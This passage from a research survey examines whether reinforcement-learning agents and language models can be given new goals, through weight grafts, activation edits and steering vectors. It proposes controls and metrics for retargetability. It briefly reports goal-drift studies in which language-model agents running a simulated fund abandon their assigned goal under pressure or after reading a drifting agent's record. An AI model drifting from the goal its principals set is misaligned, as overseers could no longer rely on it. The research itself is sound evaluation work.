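1. Fine-tune the agent, which means training it further, for 50 million steps on a new reward, such as one only for killing cows. Penalize changes to the weights heavily.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave the rest alone.
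4. Run the grafted agent for 1,000 episodes under the new reward, and compare its return with those of the original agent (the floor) and the fine-tuned agent (the ceiling).

Bush did this for twelve rewards:

| The agent earns a reward only for | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four separate rewards) | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Gathering wood | Nothing |
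| Gathering stone | A wooden pickaxe |
| Gathering coal or iron (two rewards) | A stone pickaxe |
| Making torches or arrows (two rewards) | Wood, and coal or stone, at a crafting table |
| Placing stone on water or lava (two rewards) | Stone, and a route to the water or lava |

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one. When Bush copied the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any weight that was in both sets, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

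Bush interprets this as evidence of reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but not of long-horizon reasoning that could be given a new goal. A reflex here is a direct link from a situation to an action. Fine-tuning on coal may have strengthened the agent's reflexes for gathering coal. Ten of the twelve rewards are for things the original training already rewarded the first time the agent did them, and placing stone on water or lava is useful for getting around. So the grafts may have strengthened old goals rather than installed new ones.

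Bush calls the weight evidence inconclusive because it supports two interpretations. The grafted weights might evaluate actions against goals, so that copying them changes how much each goal counts, or they might only strengthen particular reflexes. Under either interpretation, each goal seems to have its own weights, and Bush found no shared set that could be redirected to any chosen goal.

The method also can't supply a goal on request, because each graft begins with 50 million steps of training on that goal. A better test would use a held-out goal. For example, someone could make grafts for wood, stone and iron, then try to derive a coal graft from them without training on coal. If that graft sent the agent after coal, the weights would probably encode what to gather in some common way.

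### What a small graft can show

A graft can succeed without containing a representation of a goal. Retraining the corridor agent for the top exit swaps the values stored for the top and bottom squares and leaves the middle square's value unchanged. Copying those two values into the original agent is therefore enough to send it to the top exit from every square, even though neither value represents an exit.

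The penalty in the first step also makes small grafts more likely to work, because it favours solutions that leave most weights nearly unchanged. The most-changed weights then account for much of the effect of training. Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar tendency in language models even without a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights.

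Bush also argues for a link between the weights and the goals by pointing out that five fine-tuning runs on the same reward, with different random seeds, changed many of the same weights. If each run had picked its top 0.5% at random, the five sets would have had almost nothing in common. But chance may be too weak a comparison. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, two runs that differed only in their seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. Runs with different training data also overlapped more than chance, so some weights may be more likely to change regardless of the task.

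A fairer test compares runs on the same reward with runs on different rewards. Bush also found notable overlap between different rewards, particularly between hunting zombies and skeletons, and suggests that both tasks draw on exploration, survival and combat. That is plausible, but it would mean the grafted weights contain skills as well as goals.

It may not even matter much which weights training changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights of small language models on mathematics and on sorting names. They tried 20 random selections, and nearly all matched or beat training every weight, even though any two selections shared almost no weights. Performance fell sharply when they trained only 0.01% of the weights, so the result may not explain Bush's smallest grafts. The same control would be easy to run in Craftax by fine-tuning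 a random 1% of the agent's weights on killing cows. If that worked equally well, the position of Bush's most-changed weights would be poor evidence of where the agent stores a goal.

*Trying to isolate objectives* describes an earlier attempt to retrain a small agent on a second reward and read its objective from the change in weights. Retraining can also change the policy directly, and perhaps the agent's model of its surroundings, so the weight change may not isolate the objective. The author had assumed that the agent worked out its behaviour from a stored objective, and that retraining would mainly change that objective. In a modified version, the author reversed the weight change to try to reverse the agent's preference, but the resulting agent showed no sign of a reversed preference. The author suggests averaging the weight changes over several very different rewards, in the hope that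 irrelevant changes cancel out. Small agents may also have no explicit objective to find.

### Two agents that collect keys

The Heist agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps. The experimenters placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the activations as the agent walked towards it. The same channels responded every time, and their values rose and fell together, but at a different overall level for each object. This is a partial success, because the activations distinguish the objects, but there was no separate channel for the blue key to overwrite, unlike in the maze network, which had one for cheese.

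The experimenters then changed the overall level by adding one number to every activation in a layer. They tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm:

| Edit | Object collected |
|---|---|
| None | Blue key, 93% of the time |
| +4.8 in a late layer | Green key, 94% |
| −5.8 in the same layer | Red key, 52% |
| +0.30 in an early layer | Red key, 75% |
| Best value found in the first layer | Gem, 50% |

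The edits redirected the agent, and it could still navigate. But the experimenters couldn't predict which number would send the agent to which object, so they had to try many. All four objects were also targets in training, so the edits only selected among goals the agent already had.

The edits may have changed the network's record of which keys remain, rather than a goal. The keys always come in the same order, so which keys remain determines the next target. The average activation also rises each time the agent collects something, so a positive number may make the network respond as though the blue key were already gone. The experimenters suggest this is why positive numbers lead to the green key, but they aren't sure why negative numbers lead to the red one. A record of which keys remain could also explain why their probes identified the current target 99.3% of the time in one layer.

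In another test, the experimenters set the activations for three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the fourth. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed areas, whatever was in them. This reliably controls where the agent goes, but the agent may only be avoiding three arms rather than seeking the fourth, much as the reversed corridor agent only avoided the bottom exit.

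The other key-collecting agent is much smaller and moves around a 4×4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. One key is always blue, one is always purple and the third has some other colour. Picking up the right key earns a reward of nearly 1, picking up a wrong one earns 0.1, and hitting the obstacle subtracts 1. During training, the researcher switched the right colour between purple and blue every 15 rounds of collecting experience, starting with purple.

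At first the agent needed more than 15 rounds to do well at either task. Later it usually reached an average return between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end of each phase, whereas picking keys at random would earn at most about 0.4. The pattern was similar with all ten random seeds. The researcher guessed that the network had a separate goal component, which each phase of training switched while leaving the other skills in place. The researcher planned to find this component and edit it to give the agent a held-out goal, such as collecting a yellow key, which the agent had often seen but never been trained to seek.

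The published results don't cover the search for the component, so they don't show that it exists. The network could have kept its skill at moving and dodging while relearning which colour to approach, with that preference spread over many weights. The agent also changes goals only through more training, so the experiment demonstrates fast retraining rather than retargeting.

### Why a failed edit proves little

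Bush's probes covered four candidate goals and could detect only linear encodings. They could have missed a goal that the agent encodes nonlinearly, or a broader goal such as staying safe. Editing along a probe direction can also fail even if the agent encodes the goal, because the direction is chosen to predict what the agent will do, and later layers may not use it to select actions.

How much the choice of edit matters is clear from a football simulation in which Poupart and colleagues tried to make a team pass more. They held each method to about the same average change in the team's action probabilities:

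| Method | Completed passes per match |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 |
| Random change to activations | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 4.8 |
| Their activation edit | 29.8 |
| Small trained additions to the weights | 32.0 |

The gap is large, although the results varied a lot between matches. A tester who had tried only fine-tuning, with the same limit, might have concluded that this team could not learn to favour passing. After the activation edit, the team passed more often but no more accurately, since about 47% of attempted passes succeeded both before and after it.

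Whether researchers find a goal depends as much on where they look as on the method they use. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a language model's next sub-goal in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. From these outputs they could produce a correct description of the sub-goal more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to carry it out. The same technique failed on the residual stream, the running total of all the components' outputs.

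Switching off the right components can also have little effect. When the experimenters stopped those 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still carry out most sub-goals, apparently because other heads performed the same function. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. The model also seems to reread its task from the prompt as it writes, so an edit made at a single moment may not last. When the experimenters replaced what the 250 heads read from the task description, and kept the replacement for every later token, the model switched to the substituted sub-goal about 94% of the time.

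## Telling a new goal from merely changed behaviour

An edit can send an agent exactly where the experimenter wanted without giving it a new goal. Suppose a household robot normally fetches a cup from the kitchen, to the right of the hall. An experimenter wants it to fetch a book from the study, on the left, and edits its activations. The robot now turns left in the hall and goes into the study. There are four possible explanations:

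1. The edit changed the robot's goal, the outcome its planning works towards. The robot is now after the book. If someone shuts a door in its way, it looks for another way to the book.
2. The edit changed a belief, meaning stored information about the world that the planning reads. The robot is still after the cup, but its stored information puts the cup in the study. It gets round a shut door, but leaves the study once it registers that the cup isn't there.
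3. The edit changed the robot's current plan, the series of steps it has worked out. The robot is still going to the kitchen for the cup, but by way of the study. If someone shuts a door, its next plan also leads to the kitchen.
4. The edit changed only the next action. The robot turns left because the edit makes it turn left, and it would do so in any room.

A new goal and merely changed behaviour look different only when something disturbs the robot or its surroundings, so watching the robot cross the hall once is not enough to tell them apart.

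### The dial and the sensor

Changing a system's belief can produce the same behaviour as changing its goal. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on whenever its sensor reads below 20. To get the room to 23 degrees, we could turn the dial to 23 or cool the sensor so that it reads 3 degrees too low. With the cooled sensor, the heater runs whenever T − 3 < 20, where T is the true temperature, that is, whenever T < 23.

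If someone opens a window, the thermostat brings the room back to 23 degrees whether its dial was turned or its sensor was cooled, so disturbing the room doesn't reveal which change was made. It would help if the thermostat also used its reading for something else. Suppose it sounds a frost alarm when the reading falls below 5. The alarm sounds at a true temperature of 5 degrees if the dial was turned, but at 8 if the sensor was cooled, because the cooled sensor reads 3 degrees low.

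Researchers have changed beliefs separately from goals in more complicated systems. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where an agent is heading, with separate channels for the agent's beliefs and desires. The experimenters changed only the belief channel, so that the agent's real destination counted as closed and similar places counted as open. For agents that weren't in the training data, this lowered the predicted probability of the real destination by an average of 2.4 percentage points, a small but consistent effect.

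Beliefs can also affect how well an agent seems to pursue a goal. The agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) sometimes kept acting on a false belief after observing something that contradicted it. When the experimenters corrected the belief by hand, the agents succeeded much more often at the same tasks. An agent with a wrong map can likewise miss its goal while doing everything right according to that map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore also decodes the agent's map from its activations and judges its moves against that map.

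### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues tried another kind of edit on the maze network, besides marking a place in the channels that follow the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the starting square both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

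The cheese vector is a steering vector, a list of numbers that experimenters add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour. At the starting square, subtracting it must give exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. But the experimenters subtracted the same vector wherever the agent was, and on other squares the result need not match the activations for a maze without cheese.

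In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Adding the vector had no effect.

The edit might have stopped the agent from pursuing cheese or from detecting it. In many mazes, the edited agent moved just as the unedited agent did when the cheese was hidden, but in a few it moved differently. The similarity doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that detected the cheese but didn't pursue it would also move as if there were none.

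A better clue is that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. An agent that had lost interest in cheese should ignore it wherever it is. So the vector seems to change the agent's belief, by removing the information that there is cheese at a particular place. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the agent already registered the cheese. However, the evidence on transfer comes from examples rather than a count, and Mini and colleagues call the explanation that the vector hides the cheese an important approximation, but incomplete.

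Mini and colleagues made another vector by altering a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to do so. They suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it, which would be a change to the agent's goals. But the two mazes differ only in their layout, so the vector may instead carry the information that a path to the corner is open.

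Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. Neither vector gave the agent a new goal, because the agent already pursued both the cheese and the corner.

### Changing moves and plans in Sokoban

Edits to Sokoban networks give clearer examples of changed actions and plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next. They labelled its channels by what they seemed to encode, then edited them at 10,000 moments of play to see how often they could make the agent take a different move of their choosing:

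| Channels edited | What they encode | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
| Box movement | Which way a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | Which way the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |

These channels affect the agent's move only when it isn't pushing a box. The test also included moments when it was pushing one, so the low score for agent movement doesn't mean that the channels matter little.

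The score counts single moves, so even 99.7% is not evidence about the network's goal. An experimenter who chose every move could walk the agent to any square it can reach, but then the experimenter would be doing the planning. The edits also didn't touch the channels that mark the positions of the boxes and targets, so the network still had the same boxes to push onto the same targets.

The plan edits in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which sent an agent by a long route instead of a short one, lasted for whole levels. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by either route, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by either route. Rotating and mirroring each level gave 200 of each type. The experimenters used the vectors that their probes had learned. They repeated the "never" signal on the short route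 at every step, and the direction signal at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had gone that way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size:

| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random vectors | Long push | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

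An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, and so still achieved its old goal. Making the vectors much weaker or much stronger lowered the success rate. Leaving out the "never" signals also lowered it, by far more for walking than for pushing.

In another set of 200 levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. Without an edit, the agent made this mistake in all 200. The experimenters then added a signal for either stepping into the corridor or pushing the near box out of the way. With suitable edits, the agent could solve levels it had always failed. It could also solve most of them unedited if it had to wait a few steps before moving. The edits therefore gave the agent part of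 a plan for a goal it already had.

### Six controls

The first control is to move the agent's starting position while keeping the edit the same. If the edit only makes the agent turn left, the agent will turn left from the new position too, even if the new target is on the right. The rotated Sokoban levels don't provide this test, because the experimenters chose a new direction signal to suit each level.

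The next test is to block the route to the new target while leaving a longer one open. An agent with a new goal should find the longer route. But the tester should first check that the unedited agent can get round an obstacle on the way to its old goal. In Bush and colleagues' examples, when a new wall blocked the route planned for a box, the agent found another route to a target. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three examples but not in two others. An agent can therefore fail to respond to a change in its surroundings even though its goal is intact.

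Stopping the intervention midway shows whether the agent has adopted the change or follows it only while the intervention continues. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) forced a poor route on their network for the first four steps of a nearly empty level. When they stopped, the agent worked out a shorter route and left the forced one. This was the usual result when they stopped forcing a poor plan, as one would expect if the edit had changed the plan but not the goal. But they suggest another possible cause. They had edited only the current square, so the activations for other squares may still have held the old plan. This control is also uninformative for an agent without memory, such as the maze agent, because the agent retains nothing from the edit after it stops.

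Offering the old and new goals together, at equal distances, shows which one the agent prefers. Adding a third place that was never a goal helps identify an agent that only avoids the old goal, as the reversed corridor agent does.

The tester should also check whether subgoals change. A planner with a new goal should prepare for it differently, for example by fetching another tool first. In Sokoban, the nearest thing to a subgoal is the choice of which box to push or which target to fill next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for both choices and tried to change them by editing along the probes' directions. The edits worked about 5% of the time on average, compared with 49% for edits to a box's direction. The probes could predict the next box fairly well, so this may be another case where the network doesn't act on the directions that probes find.

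Even the edits to a box's direction worked mainly when they didn't trap a box. The success rate rose from 49% to 82.5% when the experimenters counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious trap. If the edits had replaced the goal of getting boxes onto targets, trapping a box should not have made an edit less likely to work.

A change in subgoals does not prove that an agent has a new goal. In the corridor levels, a signal for the later step of entering the corridor could change what the agent did first with the box, while the final goal stayed the same.

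The last control is to compare the edit with random vectors of equal size. A large enough change to the activations may alter behaviour by disrupting the network, regardless of its content. In the Sokoban levels, random vectors put the agent on the long route about 30% of the time. With only two routes, an edit that disrupts the short one may be enough to send the agent along the long one. The results for random vectors had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so a single random vector would have been a poor baseline.

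### The robot in the study

We can apply the other five controls to the household robot. Suppose it keeps its goal, beliefs and plan in memory, and corrects a belief when it sees that it is wrong. It needs a stool to reach the book and a tray to carry the cup.

| Test | New goal: fetch the book | New belief: the cup is in the study | New plan: reach the kitchen through the study | New action: turn left |
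|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the study on the right | Goes right, to the study | Goes right, to the study | Makes a new plan to reach the kitchen | Turns left |
| Shut the nearest of the study's two doors | Uses the other door and takes the book | Uses the other door and looks for the cup | Goes to the kitchen another way | Turns left, towards the shut door |
| Remove the edit halfway to the study | Goes on to the book | Goes on until it sees that the cup isn't there | Takes the best route to the kitchen | Takes the best route to the kitchen |
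| Put the cup and the book in plain view, equally near | Takes the book | Takes the cup | Takes the cup | Turns left, whatever is there |
| See which tool it fetches first | Stool | Tray | Tray | Tray |

Moving the robot's starting point distinguishes a new goal or belief from a changed plan or action. It can't distinguish a new goal from a new belief, because either would lead the robot to the study. To tell those two apart, the tester has to offer both objects or see which tool the robot fetches. Shutting the door can also work, but only if the tester watches what the robot does once it is inside.

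The predictions are less reliable for an agent that plans badly. A robot with a new goal might fail the second-door test because it never learned to use that door. An edit that stays switched on may also keep restoring a false belief that the robot would otherwise have corrected. The robot might then walk past a cup in plain view, as it would if its goal were the book.

### Do steering vectors work on new inputs?

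A steering vector that works on the examples used to build it may fail on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews tests that Tan and colleagues ran on the language models Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. The vectors came from contrasting examples, much as the cheese vector did. Their effects varied widely between inputs, and for a substantial share they had the opposite of the intended effect.

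An average gain can hide inputs on which a vector makes the desired behaviour less likely. If the vector raises the probability of that behaviour by 20 percentage points on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 10 points on the rest, the average is a gain of 11 points. A tester should therefore also report how often the vector lowers the probability.

Part of the variation comes from language models' bias towards certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced. If a vector picks up this bias, it may change only which letter the model writes next. That would be a change in behaviour without a new goal, and swapping the letters in the test would reveal it.

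The vectors also had weaker effects when the experimenters added instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour. They carried over best when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. This is a problem for a test of retargetability, because the baseline rate of such behaviour is already high. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and the pattern was similar in both models, so success with one behaviour does not reliably predict success with another.

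### When the edit changes a location

The edits that marked a place in the maze network's cheese channels are especially hard to classify. They may have changed the agent's goal to reaching the marked place, or changed its belief about where the cheese is. As far as anyone has shown, the agent uses the cheese's location only to go there, just as the simple thermostat uses its reading only to run the heater. If that is its only use, the new goal and the new belief would lead to the same moves from every starting square and around every obstacle.

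The remaining controls don't help much. The maze has no tools to fetch, so there are no subgoals to compare. In some mazes, the edited agent went past the real cheese to the marked place. This could mean it had a new goal, but the edit stayed on throughout, so the false location may have outweighed the real one.

The difference matters if someone wants to rely on the edit. An agent with a false belief still has its old goal, and may return to its old behaviour when it gets better information. False beliefs also limit what the experimenter can make the agent do, because it will only act in ways that would serve the old goal if those beliefs were true.

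To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train an agent to go to the cheese when a light is green and to stay as far from it as possible when the light is red. The experimenter would then turn the light red and edit the channels that track the cheese so that they mark an empty place. If the edit had changed the agent's belief about where the cheese is, the agent would keep away from the marked place. If it had made that place the agent's goal, the agent would go there under either light.

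## Measuring how retargetable a system is

Most systems take some new goals and not others, and they reach the ones they take with varying success. To compare them, a tester needs degrees rather than a pass or a fail, and needs four separate measures:

- Breadth is the share of the goal family that the system reaches.
- Competence is how well it does on each new goal, compared with an agent trained for that goal.
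- Cost is what it takes to set the new goal, such as the size of an edit or the number of weights, examples or training steps.
- Persistence is how much of the new behaviour survives a disturbance.

A robot that accepts any destination but usually gets lost has breadth without competence.

### Scoring a single goal

A raw success rate means little without a floor and a ceiling. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone sends a robot to the kitchen and to the garage, and it reaches each 50% of the time. It already ended up in the kitchen 45% of the time before anyone asked, and a robot trained to go there succeeds 95% of the time. For the garage, the figures are 5% and 55%. The normalized score takes both into account:

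score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means setting the goal made no difference, and 1 means the system did as well as the best available method. The kitchen scores 5/50, or 0.1, and the garage 45/50, or 0.9. In the robot tests by Li and colleagues, rewriting the negated instructions gave π0.5 a score of 0.62, with further training as the best available method.

A negative score means the change made the goal harder to reach. A score above 1 means the tester set the ceiling too low. When the floor and ceiling are close, the score is mostly noise. With a floor of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, one percentage point of luck moves the score by 0.5, so it's better to list such goals separately than to include them in the average.

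Dividing the result by the floor, as Mini and colleagues did for some of their maze edits, can mislead. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both quadruple the success rate. But if the ceiling is 90%, the first rise closes 0.03 of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the second closes 0.86.

The meaning of the score also depends on the kind of ceiling. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with a random policy as the floor and the best result the model could get with its own skills as the ceiling. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks a model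 with those errors would pick, and used the heights of the simulated towers as the ceiling. Most of the eight models scored below the ceiling on tasks like this. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task.

Both ceilings are useful. Suppose a clumsy robot can fetch any object at most 45% of the time, and it fetches a new object 44% of the time. With a floor of zero, it scores 0.49 if the ceiling is a trained robot's 90% success rate, and 0.98 if the ceiling is its own 45%. The first score shows that the robot still isn't much use, and the second shows that it pursues the new goal almost as well as its skill allows. But the own-skill ceiling is harder to establish, because the tester has to split the task into parts that the system can attempt separately. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a low score might then mean only that the model failed to work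 out how to combine the parts.

### Two systems with the same average

Two invented systems, the dabbler and the specialist, attempt the same ten held-out goals. Every goal has a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. The dabbler reaches each goal 34% of the time, so it scores 0.3 on all ten. The specialist reaches three goals 90% of the time and the other seven 10% of the time, so it scores 1 on three goals and 0 on seven, which also averages 0.3.

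A user could rely on the specialist for three of the ten goals and on the dabbler for none, but only the dabbler responds to all ten. Breadth, the share of goals a system reaches, distinguishes the two, but it depends on the score required to count a goal as reached. With a threshold of 0.5, the specialist has a breadth of 30% and the dabbler 0%. With a threshold of 0.2, the specialist still has 30%, but the dabbler has 100%. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore make either system score higher on breadth.

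Sorting the invented scores by kind of held-out goal shows more:

| Kind of held-out goal | Number of goals | Dabbler | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between trained goals | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| New combination | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Beyond the trained range | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| New kind of goal | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All goals | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The specialist succeeds only on goals where blending trained goals may be enough. The dabbler does no worse as the goals get stranger, so it may lack skill in general rather than have trouble taking new goals. The overall average also depends on the mix of test goals. If the tester adds ten more goals that lie between trained ones, and the specialist reaches them all, its average rises to 0.65 while the dabbler's stays at 0.3, even though neither system has changed.

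### Reaching everything, but not on request

A system can also have high breadth even if its outputs are unrelated to what the user wants. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) define coverage as the share of possible outputs that some input can produce from nearly every starting point. In one test, they asked language models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and used another network to rate them. With five examples in the prompt and several rounds of feedback, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had full coverage, but Qwen3-4B matched the requested formality more closely, with a median error of 0.09.

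Coverage counts a level as reached even if the user asked for a different one, so a system could have full coverage without ever reaching the level it was asked for. A tester should therefore count a goal towards breadth only if the system reaches it when asked to.

The normalized score also works for errors, where lower is better. Without examples in the prompt, the largest Qwen model in the study missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Choosing levels at random would give an average error of 1/3, and a perfect model would have an error of 0, so the Qwen model's score is (0.25 − 1/3) / (0 − 1/3), or about 0.25.

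Cheng and colleagues also work out how many trials a claim about breadth needs. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and the tester wants to see every outcome that random requests produce with probability p or more. The chance of missing any of them stays below δ if the number of trials m is at least N and

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten outcomes and both p and δ at 0.05, that takes 104 trials from each starting point. The guarantee covers only the requests, the rating method and the starting points that the tester chose.

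### From single steps to whole routes

A per-step measure can make a system look much better than it is. The maze edits by Mini and colleagues averaged 0.647 per step with one channel edited and 0.695 with eleven. Raising these figures to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of walking a whole route without a mistake. For 20 steps:

0.647²⁰ ≈ 0.00017

0.695²⁰ ≈ 0.0007

The agent would manage a perfect walk about once in 6,000 attempts in one case and once in 1,450 in the other. Two similar and fairly good per-step scores therefore give very low chances of a perfect walk, and those chances differ by a factor of four. The agent would need a per-step score of 0.966 for an even chance of a perfect walk. These figures are illustrations rather than the agent's real success rates, because the published averages mix squares at many distances.

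Making only optimal moves is also a stricter standard than reaching the goal, since an agent can recover from a wrong turn. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the share of optimal moves and the success rate for mazes with two equally short routes, sometimes with a useless key on one of them. With the key, 76.0% of the agent's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts. Without the key, the figures were 74.3% and 75.5%. The differences are small, but the agent moved optimally more often with the key and reached the goal more often without it. If every mistake had ended the attempt, an agent with 76% optimal moves would have finished a ten-step route only 6% of the time, so this one must have recovered often.

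### What a new goal costs

It is hard to compare a prompt of 50 words with 500 changed weights or 1,000 training examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale by counting bits. If θ is the trained model and T a task, the cost of reaching performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that gets there with the model's help:

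C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program contains the compressed prompt, training examples or new weights that adapt the model. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the language model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the pre-trained models in the study scored above 29.6%. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so each reported length is only an upper bound.

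They measured new tasks rather than new goals for a planner, but we can count edits the same way. In the maze network, channel 55 has 256 positions, so specifying a new target takes 8 bits once the tester has found the channel and chosen a value. Bush's smallest weight transplants changed 500 of about 5 million weights. At 23 bits for each position and 32 for each value, that is about 27,500 bits, and the next goal needs a new set. Information that the tester finds once and reuses for every goal is better evidence of a goal representation than information the tester must find again for each goal.

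This count leaves out the work of finding the program. The 27,500 bits exclude the retraining done for each of Bush's transplants. A tester should therefore report the work of finding an edit separately from the size of the edit.

Retargetability can also be measured by how much the agent's behaviour has to change. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) examines whether an agent can get from its default policy to every goal-related state through a finite number of limited updates. The size of each update is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the limit is 0.1, an agent that turns right half the time can raise that to about 72% in one update and 90% in a second. This measure suits agents that change goals by learning. It is less suitable for a route-finder, because typing a new address takes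 almost no effort but may change the directions completely.

### Persistence after a disturbance

In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) uses "persistence" for the way seemingly goal-directed systems return to their earlier path after an error. A simple measure of persistence is the normalized score with a disturbance divided by the score without one. A system whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 has kept 75% of it.

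The disturbance can be physical, or it can be pressure towards another goal. Everitt and colleagues gave each action in one task a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and in another task they made the tower fall and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimizing emissions, then sent them messages in favour of profit. The drift score is the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2.

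A model that initially puts only 30% into suitable stocks can't drift by more than 0.3, so weak pursuit of the goal can look like steadiness. Arike and colleagues also set negative differences to zero before averaging, so random variation raises the score. If chance alone moved half the runs up by 0.1 and half down by 0.1, the average drift would be 0.05 rather than 0.

They also changed the goal partway through. The model first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. They scored what the model failed to do as well as what it did, because a model can buy the right stocks and still keep all the wrong ones. The same check is useful after any retargeting, since an agent may start on a new goal without undoing its work on the old one.

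A system that keeps its goal under one disturbance may not keep it under another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most recent models keep their goal under this kind of pressure, but often drift when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that drifted.

### Goal-directedness is a different quantity

A tester might hope to borrow an existing measure of how strongly a system pursues goals. The most developed one is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett: we may credit a system with a goal to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. The calculation has four steps:

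1. Choose a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value.
2. For every average utility that the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's real policy π.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

In symbols:

MEG_U(π) = max over π̂ of E_π [ Σ ( log π̂(d|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

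Here π̂ is one of the policies from step 2, d is a decision, s is what the system observes, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and E_π is the average over the system's real behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts this also picks the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

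None of this tests whether anyone can replace the goal. The corridor agent always takes the shortest way to the bottom exit, so that goal predicts its behavior perfectly. It therefore gets the highest possible MEG, even though it can't be given another goal.

A system can also have a low MEG even though it is easy to retarget. Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and a bell on the other, and always goes to whichever one its trainer names. If the trainer names each half the time, neither "get the cheese" nor "get the bell" predicts the mouse's moves better than a coin toss. Its MEG is 0 for either goal, although it follows both instructions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that for agents like this, the measure has to include the instruction. The utility function can then reward reaching the named object, and the MEG rises to 0.69. This result still covers only the instructions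 that the trainer actually gave.

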